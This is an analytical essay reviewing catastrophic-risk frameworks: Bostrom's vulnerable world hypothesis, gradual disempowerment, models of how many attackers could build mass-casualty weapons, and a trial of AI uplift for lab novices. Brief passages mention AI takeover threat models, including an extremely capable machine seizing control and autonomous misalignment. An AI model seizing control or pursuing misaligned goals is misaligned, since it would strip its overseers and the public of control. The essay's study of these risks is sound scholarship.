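Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a reprint of a 2018 paper, argue that researchers have spent too much effort on spectacular hazards. They borrow a formula from disaster studies:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the outside source of harm, vulnerability is the weakness that allows it to do damage, and exposure is the contact between them. A strong earthquake is a hazard, but it becomes a disaster only if there are buildings in the earthquake zone that could collapse. Nobody has units for these quantities, so the formula, unlike p = c × g × e, can't be used to calculate a probability. But it is a reminder that people can reduce a risk without changing the hazard.

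A "boring apocalypse" is a slow collapse caused by several interacting weaknesses, without an explosion or plague to set it off. Liu and colleagues take the idea partly from historians of failed civilizations, who describe societies that became so fragile that an ordinary shock could destroy them. If the world ends this way, governments could prevent one dramatic threat after another without making it any safer.

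One classification divides vulnerabilities into four types. Ontological vulnerabilities, such as the need for food and air, come with being human. Passive ones exist because nobody has built a defence, and active ones are side effects of things people do. Intended ones exist because someone wants them. For example, a state that keeps its nuclear force on a hair trigger accepts a higher risk of accidental war in return for a more convincing deterrent.

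Applying this approach to the pandemic shifts attention from the terrorists to everyone else. Weak global institutions are a passive vulnerability, while greeting people by touch, crowded travel networks and distrust of the authorities are active ones. Oddly, Liu and colleagues list the existence of "omnicidal" agents, people who want to kill everyone, as an intended vulnerability, though such people seem much more like part of the hazard. The approach suggests two countermeasures: competent public health authorities and public trust in what they say, which watching everyone could damage.

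Liu and colleagues think AI-assisted surveillance could greatly strengthen efforts to stop a rogue group from engineering a pandemic. They think it could also help a totalitarian regime find and repress its opponents, and could unsettle nuclear deterrence by revealing weapons that had been safely hidden. A country that fears its weapons are no longer safe from a first strike may be quicker to use them. Liu and colleagues don't estimate which of these effects would be largest. They admit that their own remedies could also backfire, and compare this to illnesses that doctors cause.

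*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, by Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), is the most general of the newer schemes. It treats the world's economies, governments and cultures as one connected system and holds that this system itself produces much of global catastrophic risk by creating both hazards and vulnerabilities. It does so partly through destabilising feedback, in which a change in one place can cause more change of the same kind until something breaks. Stabilising feedback counteracts change, so it can keep a society in a bad condition as well as a good one.

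On this view, the virus in the example is not really an outside shock, because the science that made it possible, the flights that carry it and the supply chains that fail when workers fall ill are all parts of one world economy. Arnscheidt and colleagues review earlier work that traces global crises partly to growing connectedness and shrinking diversity. This suggests keeping spare capacity and more than one way of doing essential things. It might also be a reason not to put the whole world under a single authority. They describe their framework as a way to connect ideas, not as a complete causal model, so it is of little help in comparing the sizes of different risks.

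Lists of hazards are still common. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) covers climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, military AI and asteroids. Such lists are easier to divide among experts, but they can easily omit a gradual loss of trust in government.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Philosophers of AI have a similar disagreement about speed. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls a risk decisive if an abrupt, large-scale event would cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The standard example is an extremely capable machine that takes control. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse. She compares this to climate change, where emissions that each look minor add up to a major total. Ord, by contrast,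 treats a catastrophe as "a single decisive event".

Kasirzadeh's main illustration is an imagined world in 2040. AI systems flood public debate with fakes, criminals break into household devices, small laboratories design deadlier pathogens, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Governments also watch people more closely, citizens resist, and governments respond with still more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. None of these troubles would end civilization by itself. She presents the scenario as a thought experiment, so it shows how such a collapse might work without showing that one is likely.

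The engineered pandemic could follow either path. A sufficiently lethal virus would be decisive. A milder one might trigger the collapse of a society whose hospitals, economy and public trust were already failing. In that case, repairing those in time would be the most useful countermeasure. Stopping one group of terrorists would help less, because some other shock could do the same damage later.

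*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slow catastrophe that needs no trigger. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because these systems depend on human work. Workers' pay has made up about 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending, which most people fund by working, makes up around 70%.

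If AI systems did most work better and more cheaply than humans, firms that kept humans in charge would lose to firms that did not. Most income would no longer go to workers. A state funded by taxes from AI companies would have little reason to represent its citizens, and the companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion in their favour. People might remain comfortable while losing any real say over the future. In a worse case, they could no longer afford land, energy or food.

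Gradual loss of control can happen without anyone planning it or any AI system rebelling. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) therefore classes it as unintentional and caused by many agents, and concludes that much of the remedy would lie in managing how society adopts AI and in meeting people's economic needs. Police surveillance might never detect a crime, even if it covered every manager who replaced an employee with a machine.

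Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts leave out resistance. The many feedback loops described by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues all make matters worse. Historically, people have organised against technologies and changed how societies used them, and Jedlička expects serious social conflict over AI well before any slide into powerlessness is complete.

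Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that people would not necessarily notice the change and coordinate to stop it, because apparent prosperity could hide their loss of influence, and economic, cultural and political pressures would reinforce one another. Their argument also gives a reason to distrust historical precedent, since past strikers had leverage because someone needed their labour. But that leverage would disappear only gradually, so much depends on whether people resist while they still have it. Jedlička is right that the outcome is far from automatic, but people may not resist in time.

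The idea that surveillance can itself be a slow danger has support outside the literature on AI. *What could go wrong?*, a review of published lists of catastrophes, describes an exercise in which 32 scientists proposed 96 neglected global risks and chose the 15 most important. They included "supercharged surveillance states" out of concern that societies could become locked into regimes that leave citizens less able to respond to extraordinary crises.

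### Which risks watching individuals could prevent

Surveillance of individuals can prevent a catastrophe only if someone does something recognisable beforehand and someone else is willing and able to stop them. The table applies this test to eight risks. Its entries are judgements based on the schemes above, made on the generous assumption that the watchers are competent and honest.

| Risk | How it begins | Could watching individuals prevent it? | Other ways to reduce it |
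|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | Naturally | No | Detection and deflection; food grown without sunlight |
| Supervolcano | Naturally | No | Warning systems; food grown without sunlight |
| Deliberate pandemic | A few people intend it | Often, if watchers recognise the preparations in time | Control of dangerous materials; early detection of outbreaks; vaccines |
| Laboratory accident | A few people make a mistake | Partly: observing work in laboratories could help, but observing everyone else would not | Safer designs and routines; abandoning the riskiest experiments |
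| Nuclear war | Leaders decide on it, or a warning system fails | Rarely: it might expose a rogue officer, but not correct a false alarm or overrule a president | Diplomacy; disarmament; more reliable warning systems |
| Climate change | Billions of people contribute openly | No | International agreements; cleaner energy |
| AI | Misuse, faulty goals, careless organisations or competition | Partly: it could catch some misuse and carelessness | Safety testing; monitoring of the systems themselves; agreements between developers |
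| Slow institutional decay | Many people contribute without planning it | No, and it could make the decay worse | Accountable institutions; measures that preserve public trust and influence |

The nuclear entry depends on who conducts the surveillance. A national police force cannot restrain the leader it works for, so preventing a deliberate nuclear war would take an authority above the state, which is more a matter of global governance than of surveillance. For AI, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates autonomous misalignment, harmful use, organizational failure and competitive deployment, and notes that they need not share the same safeguards. Surveillance may not help against a firm that openly releases an unsafe system to keep up with its rivals.

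The eight rows should not count equally. *What could go wrong?* reports that Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, with AI as the largest contributor. Surveillance of individuals addresses only some of the ways AI could cause such a catastrophe. The case for surveillance is strongest for deliberate pandemics. If they, or other weapons within the reach of small groups, made up most of the total danger, that one row could justify a great deal of surveillance. Whether it did would depend on how easy such weapons became to make and how many people would use them.

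## The vulnerable world hypothesis and its four types of vulnerability

In his 2019 paper, Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or technology. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been some shade of grey, meaning moderately harmful or a mixture of good and bad. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that would destroy the civilization that invented it, either inevitably or unless people took unusual steps to prevent it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

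Bostrom uses "technology" broadly, to include scientific ideas, ways of organising people and ideologies as well as machines, so a black ball need not be a weapon.

### The hypothesis and its threshold

The vulnerable world hypothesis is, roughly, that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom states it more exactly as a conditional. If technological development continues, people will at some point acquire a set of capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely". The only exception is a civilization that "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition", which is his name for the way the world is run now. It has three features:

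1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch people and step in reliably enough to make illegal acts by individuals or small groups virtually impossible, even acts that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, particularly where vital security interests are at stake.
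3. Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

A well-run country can still meet this description. Every competent government tries to prevent murder, but some people commit it anyway. Bostrom worries about how much harm such small failures would do if individuals had far more destructive power. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that the first two features define a civilization mostly by what it lacks. The default condition therefore covers very different societies, from liberal democracies to police states that still fail to catch everyone.

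Civilizational devastation means any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than 50% in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Of the roughly 8 billion people alive today, 15% is about 1.2 billion. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the world's population. The economic threshold is also beyond anything on record. The Great Depression reduced world GDP by an estimated 15% or less, and the world economy recovered most of the loss within a few years.

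Humanity could recover from a disaster of this size, so it need not be existential. Bostrom calls a stricter version, in which the default outcome is an existential catastrophe, the x-VWH. He mostly uses the lower threshold because he wants to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. Someone who values living in a sovereign state, for example, might still prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust.

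The lower threshold makes the hypothesis easier to believe but complicates the case for acting on it. If the drastic measures could lead to permanent tyranny, adopting them because of the ordinary hypothesis may risk an irreversible disaster to avoid a recoverable one. The x-VWH would justify a greater risk, but it is a stronger claim and needs stronger evidence.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilization is not doomed, because people might leave the default condition in time or invent a defence that closes the vulnerability. If no defence is possible and civilization keeps the dangerous technology, the world stays vulnerable permanently.

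Nielsen proposes a rough opposite of the vulnerable world hypothesis, the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to appear, even if the default condition continues. He sees a continuum of positions between the two hypotheses.

He also describes how a civilization could be vulnerable without suspecting it. In his example, a planet has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But magnesium burns so hot that it can break down carbon dioxide and keep burning with the oxygen released. Anyone with a little oxygen and a strong spark could start a fire that spread across the planet, and only people who knew a good deal of chemistry would realise it was possible.

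The example does not make it more likely that Earth has a similar weakness. Someone might even argue that if destruction were easy, it would already have happened by chance. Nielsen answers that only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange matter arise by chance, whereas a person who understands the science can search for the dangerous ones.

### Type-1: "easy nukes"

A Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes civilizational devastation extremely likely. Bostrom illustrates this by changing one fact about the atomic bomb. Building one requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two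 sheets of glass.

Szilard would want to keep this secret. He could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without explaining why, and each explanation would spread the secret. Even if he convinced the American government to ban nuclear physics, the students and professors it expelled would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would make the discovery independently. The government could confiscate batteries and windows, but pieces of glass would remain for years.

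In Bostrom's optimistic version of what follows, people flee the cities and give up electricity and glass, and the authorities enforce the ban with paid informers, police raids and summary executions. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until no one left can build them. The danger returns once the survivors' descendants relearn how to make glass and electricity.

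The world in this story is vulnerable because hundreds of people, acting separately and for different reasons, would each destroy at least one city, though none of them could destroy civilization alone. The number of attacks needed to do that depends on how destructive each one is. If every attack killed a million people, it would take about 1,200 to kill 15% of the world's population, though the economic threshold might be reached sooner. An attack that killed 1.2 billion people would be enough on its own. A more destructive weapon can therefore be much harder to make and still create a Type-1 vulnerability.

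Bostrom illustrates this trade-off with two scenarios in which five semi-skilled people need a year to make a weapon. In "moderately easy nukes", they produce one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Terrorism would become considerably more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive, so this might not count as a civilizational vulnerability. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same effort produces a pathogen that can kill billions of people after release at a single point. This does count, and he expects that some group would probably destroy civilization within a few years. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. The forecast depends heavily on how many such groups exist and how competent they are, which cannot be determined from the thought experiment.

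### Type-2a: "safe first strike"

Type-1 vulnerabilities depend on people with very unusual motives. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and, in the default condition, face incentives that would lead quite normal leaders to do so.

Bostrom again starts from nuclear history. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers had a reasonably secure second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Missile submarines were especially valuable because strategists thought no attacker could find and sink them all. Before the mid-1960s, the United States had been much readier, in its war plans, to strike first in a crisis.

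In the "safe first strike" scenario, submarines are easy to track, missile launches are hard to detect, and a nuclear explosion destroys other nuclear weapons over a much wider area than it does in reality. Whichever country attacks first survives fairly well, or at least believes it will, and the other is destroyed. Even if neither government wants a war, either could start one out of fear that the other is about to attack.

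Part of this scenario may once have been close to the truth. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled a period of the Cold War when the navy could identify individual Soviet submarines and knew exactly where they were. Scholars still disagree about how near the world came to nuclear war. Bostrom cites an estimate that the superpowers had a less than 50% chance of avoiding one, but he also notes that the prominent international security scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought the risk was always very low.

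### Type-2b: "worse global warming"

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people have incentives to do something slightly damaging, and the combined damage devastates civilization, though none of them could do so alone. In Bostrom's example, the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is, so the world faces warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. Fossil fuels might also be cheaper and more plentiful, and clean energy harder to develop.

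He concedes that civilization would probably never have arisen on such a planet, because carbon dioxide levels in the distant past were about ten times today's level. A more realistic variant involves CFCs, industrial gases that damaged the ozone layer and also trap heat very effectively. Industry might have found them far more useful than it did, and their effect on the climate might have been severe but delayed.

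Bostrom uses a simple model to ask whether greater altruism would help. Suppose that an action saves each person who takes it a fraction X of their annual income, and that civilization is devastated if half the world's population takes it. Few people would take the action if X were zero, but more would as X rose, and he thinks that less than 1% of income may be enough to tempt half of humanity. If people became altruistic enough to raise that threshold from 1% to 2%, the change would prevent disaster only when the action saved between 1% and 2%.

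The 1% is a guess based on how little most people give to global charity. Bostrom admits that people might sacrifice considerably more to avoid contributing to a harm than to do good, in which case the model would be too pessimistic.

### Type-0: "surprising strangelets"

In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, and the people who discover the technology devastate civilization by accident. This can happen without bad motives or bad incentives. Two American nuclear tests show how it could happen.

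The first is the Trinity test of 1945, which some people had feared would ignite the air. The physicist Edward Teller had raised the possibility in 1942, and a study that Oppenheimer ordered correctly found it unreasonable to expect. At the end of their report, in a passage Bostrom quotes, the scientists still called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support.

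In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Scientists had calculated that it would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8 according to the reference site Nuclear Weapon Archive. It yielded 15 megatons, two and a half times the prediction.

According to Bostrom, the Castle Bravo scientists assumed that only one form of the lithium in the bomb, lithium-6, would add to the explosion, but lithium-7 added even more. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* also attributes the unexpectedly large explosion to the lithium fuel. However, the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) says that exactly how and why the scientists miscalculated was still classified. Kunkle and Ristvet's *Castle Bravo* (2013) reports that fallout overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation, and that this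 was the only American nuclear test to cause prompt harm to civilians. The fallout also contaminated the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat.

The range of 4 to 8 megatons allowed only for the uncertainties that the scientists knew about. The assurance that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere could have had the same weakness. In a scenario that Bostrom calls "Castle Bravissimo", a nuclear explosion can ignite the atmosphere, the scientists of 1945 overlook this as easily as their successors overlooked lithium-7, and the Trinity test ends all life on Earth.

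Castle Bravissimo may not be a pure Type-0 case, because rivalry between countries could also be to blame. Suppose the scientists had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and had known that another ten years of study would settle the question. They would presumably have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. That would make it a Type-2a vulnerability in which destruction is possible but not certain. For a true Type-0 case, Bostrom requires that the people in charge would have used the technology even if they had been able to coordinate, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the risks.

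His clearer example is "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment starts a process that turns ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists have analysed this possibility and found the chance negligible. Bostrom agrees that such a disaster would be very surprising, but thinks a hidden flaw in the analysis would be a far more likely explanation than extraordinarily bad luck.

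*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a lawyer's assessment of the related fear that an experiment could create a dangerous black hole, gives some reason to take hidden flaws seriously. It finds that the work behind the safety assurances lacked independence, and that physicists repeatedly gave supposedly airtight assurances, then quietly abandoned them when the science behind them failed. The lawyer still thinks a disaster very unlikely. The changes in argument don't prove that the experiment is dangerous, but they suggest that people should be less confident in the latest argument than its supporters are.

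### What would stabilise each type

Bostrom says the world is stabilised against a vulnerability when it has left the default condition in a way that prevents the catastrophe. His main remedies are extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. Which of them would work depends on the type of vulnerability.

| Type | Who causes the harm | Preventive policing | Global governance |
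|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1, "easy nukes" | A few people with very unusual motives | Essential | Also needed if any state refuses to police its own people |
| Type-2a, "safe first strike" | A few powerful states | Little help, and possibly harmful | Essential |
| Type-2b, "worse global warming" | A great many people with ordinary motives | Ordinary law enforcement is usually enough | Needed to make every state take part |
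| Type-0, "surprising strangelets" | Responsible people who make a mistake | No direct help | Little direct help, though it could enforce caution once someone suspected the danger |

Near-perfect policing is central only to addressing Type-1 vulnerabilities, and the universal surveillance Bostrom considers is mainly a response to them. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, one country that failed to stop its terrorists would endanger everyone. The world might then need both near-perfect policing and a global authority to compel reluctant states.

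Policing does not solve a Type-2a problem because the dangerous actor is the state. Stronger policing might make things worse, since the bloodiest wars in history depended on governments that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people. An effective global authority could order every country to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors to check. Friendlier relations between countries would also help. Bostrom remarks that the possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

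In the "worse global warming" scenario, emissions take time to build up, so governments can punish polluters afterwards and miss a few without catastrophe. Some other Type-2b cases would need closer control. For example, Bostrom imagines a "runaway mob" that grows as it spreads and kills anyone who refuses to join. The police would have to stop it early.

Type-0 disasters happen because well-meaning people misjudge a risk, and neither remedy addresses that cause. More careful research could help, provided that less careful laboratories did not develop the same technology first. Bostrom therefore claims only that policing and governance together would stabilise "most vulnerabilities". A Type-0 black ball would make the vulnerable world hypothesis true but give hardly any reason to adopt his remedies. The Castle Bravo miscalculation, the best historical evidence in this part of his argument,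 supports independent checks on dangerous experiments much more than watching the public.

Halting all technological development would in theory protect against all four types. Bostrom rejects this because it is unrealistic and because, if it succeeded, it would cause permanent stagnation, which he counts as an existential catastrophe.

### Is invention like drawing from an urn?

The urn makes disaster seem more inevitable than it may be. Suppose, for illustration, that every invention has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a black ball, whatever people have drawn before. The chance of having drawn at least one after n inventions is

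1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

This comes to about 63% after 10,000 inventions and over 99% after 50,000. Under these assumptions, the only way to avoid a black ball for good is to stop drawing. But the calculation assumes that black balls exist and that people draw blindly, and both assumptions are open to question.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that Bostrom treats technological development as essentially random, like drawing balls blindly from an urn, and then tries to control its products through surveillance and governance. Ćirković thinks it would make more sense to look into the urn, identify the black balls and leave them there. He considers this possible in principle because engineers develop technologies step by step from existing ones, so researchers could map in advance where the dangerous ones lie. He also objects to the claim that humanity has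 merely been lucky so far, since luck is notoriously hard to prove.

Ćirković is right that the metaphor leaves out foresight, but how much this weakens the hypothesis depends on how much people can foresee. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine", and within twelve years the United States had built an atomic bomb. A map drawn by the best experts of 1933 might have marked that branch as harmless. Ćirković cites similar mistakes by other experts to show that people are too quick to call things impossible, but these mistakes are just as much evidence against the reliability of his map.

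The urn is also misleading because each ball has a fixed colour, while the danger of a real technology depends on the world around it. Nielsen came to think it was too simple to assume, as he once had, that the laws of physics and a civilization's level of technology determine whether an easy route to catastrophe exists. For example, whether a particular molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on the antibodies people's immune systems can already make.

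Social conditions matter in the same way. The ships and weapons that let Europeans conquer other continents did not destroy the societies that made them, but Bostrom suggests they were a black ball for many of the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia.

Bostrom's formal definitions account for social conditions better than his metaphor does. He defines the first three types relative to the semi-anarchic default condition, so a technology that is a black ball in one political order may be grey in another. However, that condition covers only policing, governance and motives. A reader who relies on it alone could easily overlook good hospitals, public trust and spare food supplies, which also affect whether an attack becomes a catastrophe.

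Bostrom suggested several changes to the urn metaphor to address its limitations. The balls could have different textures that give some clue to their colour. This makes room for differential technological development, in which people slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a strategy that makes no sense if every colour is a surprise. Elastic bands could join some of the balls, so that pulling out one pulls out others. The urn could be a long tube, because some inventions have to come before others, and a society is unlikely to use both jet planes and flint axes. Many people would also be reaching in at once, competing for "gold and glory, and citations".

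Bostrom accepts much of what Ćirković asks for when he gives the balls textures that hint at their colour and makes the urn a tube, so that some technologies must be invented before others. But he also describes a crowd reaching into the urn, which makes Ćirković's remedy harder to carry out, because a scientist who recognises a black ball and leaves it alone does not stop someone else from drawing it. Even a perfect map of the urn would work only if everyone who could use it to reach a black ball chose not to, or if someone could stop them.

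## How many people would destroy the world, and could they?

A Type-1 vulnerability exists only if some people would use a civilization-destroying weapon and could get one. Nobody can observe either condition directly, because no such weapon exists. The evidence comes from the few groups that have tried something similar, simple mathematical models and, since 2026, a laboratory trial.

### Who would want to

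Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and that no punishment would deter them. That would be more than 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people, far more than the 1,200 attackers who would be enough if each killed a million.

He bases the figure on how much human characters and circumstances vary, rather than on surveys or crime statistics. With so much variation, he argues, a few people will do almost anything, for reasons that might include ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, mental illness and plain curiosity. After the first attack, everyone would know it could be done, and more people would think of doing it. His closest real comparison is with malicious hackers, some of whom have shut down city services for ransom, but he accepts that far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon.

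These motives are not equally dangerous. Most terrorists want something, such as territory or a change of policy, and they need someone alive to grant it. Governments can sometimes bargain with them, and a virus that would also kill their own supporters is a poor weapon for them. People who want everyone dead, the omnicidal agents in Liu and colleagues' list of vulnerabilities, have no reason to bargain, but they are hard to find. Someone might think suffering matters so much more than anything else that an empty planet would be an improvement, but holding that view is a long way from acting on it.

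Bostrom's threshold increases the number of potential attackers, since someone can want to kill 15% of humanity without wanting to kill all of it. For example, a sect that expected its own members to survive might be willing to try.

Shoko Asahara, the leader of the sect Aum Shinrikyo, foretold an apocalyptic war that his followers would survive. The group had thousands of members, plenty of money and trained scientists, and it worked on biological and chemical weapons. Its biological attacks apparently killed nobody, but in March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

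Aum shows that some people would try to destroy the world, and that they can organise. Bostrom's figure of one in a million treats attackers as isolated individuals, but a sect can pool the skills and savings of people who would have achieved nothing alone, and it can talk members into things they would never have considered. But Aum's biological weapons programme failed, even though the group was rich and had years to work. Secrecy probably made the work harder, because people hiding a project cannot ask outside experts why it keeps going wrong.

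Attacks of this kind have been very rare. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports discussions among Swiss life scientists, most of whom rated the risk of misuse as very low compared with other criminal and terrorist threats. They pointed out that many of the tools had been available for years and that research-related misuse had happened on a large scale only once, in the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States.

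This record has at least three possible explanations: few people want to cause a catastrophe, those who do lack the ability, or the authorities stop more plots than the public hears about. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because of technological limits, and that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available.

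We cannot tell from the historical record whether attackers are missing because they lack the ability or because hardly anyone wants to attack, since people who never had the means never had to choose. The answer matters a great deal. Protection that depends on lack of ability disappears as the technology spreads, but much of the protection remains if hardly anyone wants to attack.

### Multiplying people by probability

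Sotos (2017) turned the question into a calculation in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*. He was partly trying to explain why astronomers have found no other civilizations, and he suggested that they invent biotechnology, which then destroys them.

His model has two parameters. E is the number of people, groups or states that control a means of ending civilization. P is the probability that any one of them sets it off in a given year. If they act independently and the first use is fatal, the probability that civilization survives for y years is

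(1 − P)^(E × y)

and the median survival time, the point at which half of all such civilizations would have ended, is approximately

0.7 / (E × P) years.

P covers accidents and stupidity as well as malice, so it is broader than the apocalyptic residual. E includes only those who could both make the weapon and deliver it despite any defences. Sotos puts E at about 2 for nuclear weapons, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia.

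To see how large E might become for biotechnology, Sotos searched PubMed, an index of medical research, for articles published between 2008 and 2015 on genetic techniques. The articles listed more than 1.5 million different author names, and almost 180,000 of those names appeared on at least five articles. Sotos treats these people as having skills that a few new discoveries could make dangerous. He does not claim that all of them could build a weapon, and he says the number engineering artificial organisms is certainly far smaller.

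The table gives some results. The rows with 180,000 people are calculated here from his formula, and the others use combinations that he discusses.

| People able to end civilization (E) | Yearly chance that each does so (P) | Median survival | Time until the risk reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2,900 | 1,000 years | 14 years |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 700 years | 10 years |
| 180,000 | 1 in 10 million | 39 years | 7 months |
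| 180,000 | 1 in a billion | 3,900 years | 56 years |
| 1 million | 1 in a billion | 700 years | 10 years |

The million in the last row comes from an imagined future in which hospitals worldwide employ people who engineer viruses every working day to treat patients. If E grows by 1% a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190.

The arithmetic is sound, but nobody knows P. For 180,000 people, the median is 39 years if P is one in 10 million and 3,900 years if P is one in a billion. The result therefore depends on a guess about human nature, which the model provides no way to check. E is nearly as uncertain. Someone with five papers on genetic techniques may know one part of the work very well and depend on colleagues for everything else. Aum's biologists, who tried and failed, would not have counted towards E.

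Still, under the model, if the number of capable people grows a thousandfold, the risk stays the same only if each person becomes a thousand times less likely to act. Societies have no obvious way to bring that about.

Estimates of how long humanity would last also depend on whether a model measures the time to collapse or to extinction. Sotos generalised earlier work by Cooper, who assumed a population of 10 billion in which each person has a one in 10 million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half the population. Cooper found that humanity would last 8,000 years on average before extinction. But those numbers imply about 1,000 attacks in the first year. Civilization would presumably collapse at once, and the 8,000 years would be how long a small remnant survived.

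### How many steps stand in the way

Sotos treats each person as either having the weapon or not. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) look at how people acquire that ability, and ask whether the greater danger comes from the many attackers with few resources or the handful with a lot.

Sandberg and Nelson describe an attack as a chain of steps, from the first intention to the release, that an attacker must complete. More powerful attackers are more likely to complete each step, but weak attackers greatly outnumber strong ones.

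Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 strong attackers each have a 90% chance of passing any given step, and 100,000 weak ones each have a 30% chance. The table shows the expected number of successes in each group if everyone tried.

| Steps in the chain | Successful strong attackers | Successful weak attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 243 |

If an attack takes ten steps, a successful attacker is probably strong, even though weak attackers outnumber strong ones 10,000 to one. If it takes five, weak attackers account for almost all the danger. Sandberg and Nelson similarly find that if an attack happened, the culprit would probably be powerful, but that weak attackers can quickly become the greater risk as the number of steps falls.

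Montague (2023) notes that the paper's conclusion about which attackers matter most might not hold if one step is much harder than the rest. A single very hard step could keep out nearly all the amateurs even if every other step became easy. The difficulty of getting plutonium has done roughly this for nuclear weapons.

The model therefore partly supports both Bostrom's fear and his critics. Gradual improvement in tools could suddenly increase the number of people able to attack. But while the chain remains long, states and well-funded organisations are the more likely attackers. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes a recent article by Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson (also of the risk-chain paper), who complain that the "lone wolf virus terrorist" gets too much attention, which they think leaves threats from states and terrorist groups dangerously under-examined.

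History also gives good reason to consider states, not just lone individuals. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique of Bostrom, observes that states caused all the human-made disasters closest to his threshold. The Mongol conquests, for instance, may have killed more than 10% of the world's people. We can infer little from this about what individuals would do with the same power, since none has ever had it.

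### Is the chain getting shorter?

Predictions that amateurs will soon be able to engineer dangerous organisms are not new. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a 2014 article, treats the danger from amateur biologists as one of several "myths" and traces it through earlier publications. One from 2003 described the home molecular laboratory as "not far off". Another, from 2008, asked readers to imagine practically anybody of average intelligence being able to create new organisms in a garage. This history does not refute the predictions, since the danger would still matter if it arrived late, but it suggests that people who know what a technique can do in principle tend to underestimate how much practice it takes.

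AI systems might supply some of that practice by telling a beginner what went wrong and what to try next. Hong and colleagues tested this idea in a randomized trial of 153 laboratory novices, reported in 2026. The trial found no significant difference on its main outcome between novices with access to AI models from mid-2025 and those without it.

This trial is better evidence than any written test of a model's knowledge, because the participants had to do the work. It counts against the claim that AI already let anyone do laboratory biology by mid-2025. It is weaker evidence that AI gave no help at all, since a trial of 153 people can easily miss a modest effect. It also tested complete beginners, while the people closest to being dangerous may already have some training and be stuck on one or two steps.

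The result is also quickly becoming outdated, because AI models have become much more capable since then. No comparable trial of the 2026 models appears to have been published.

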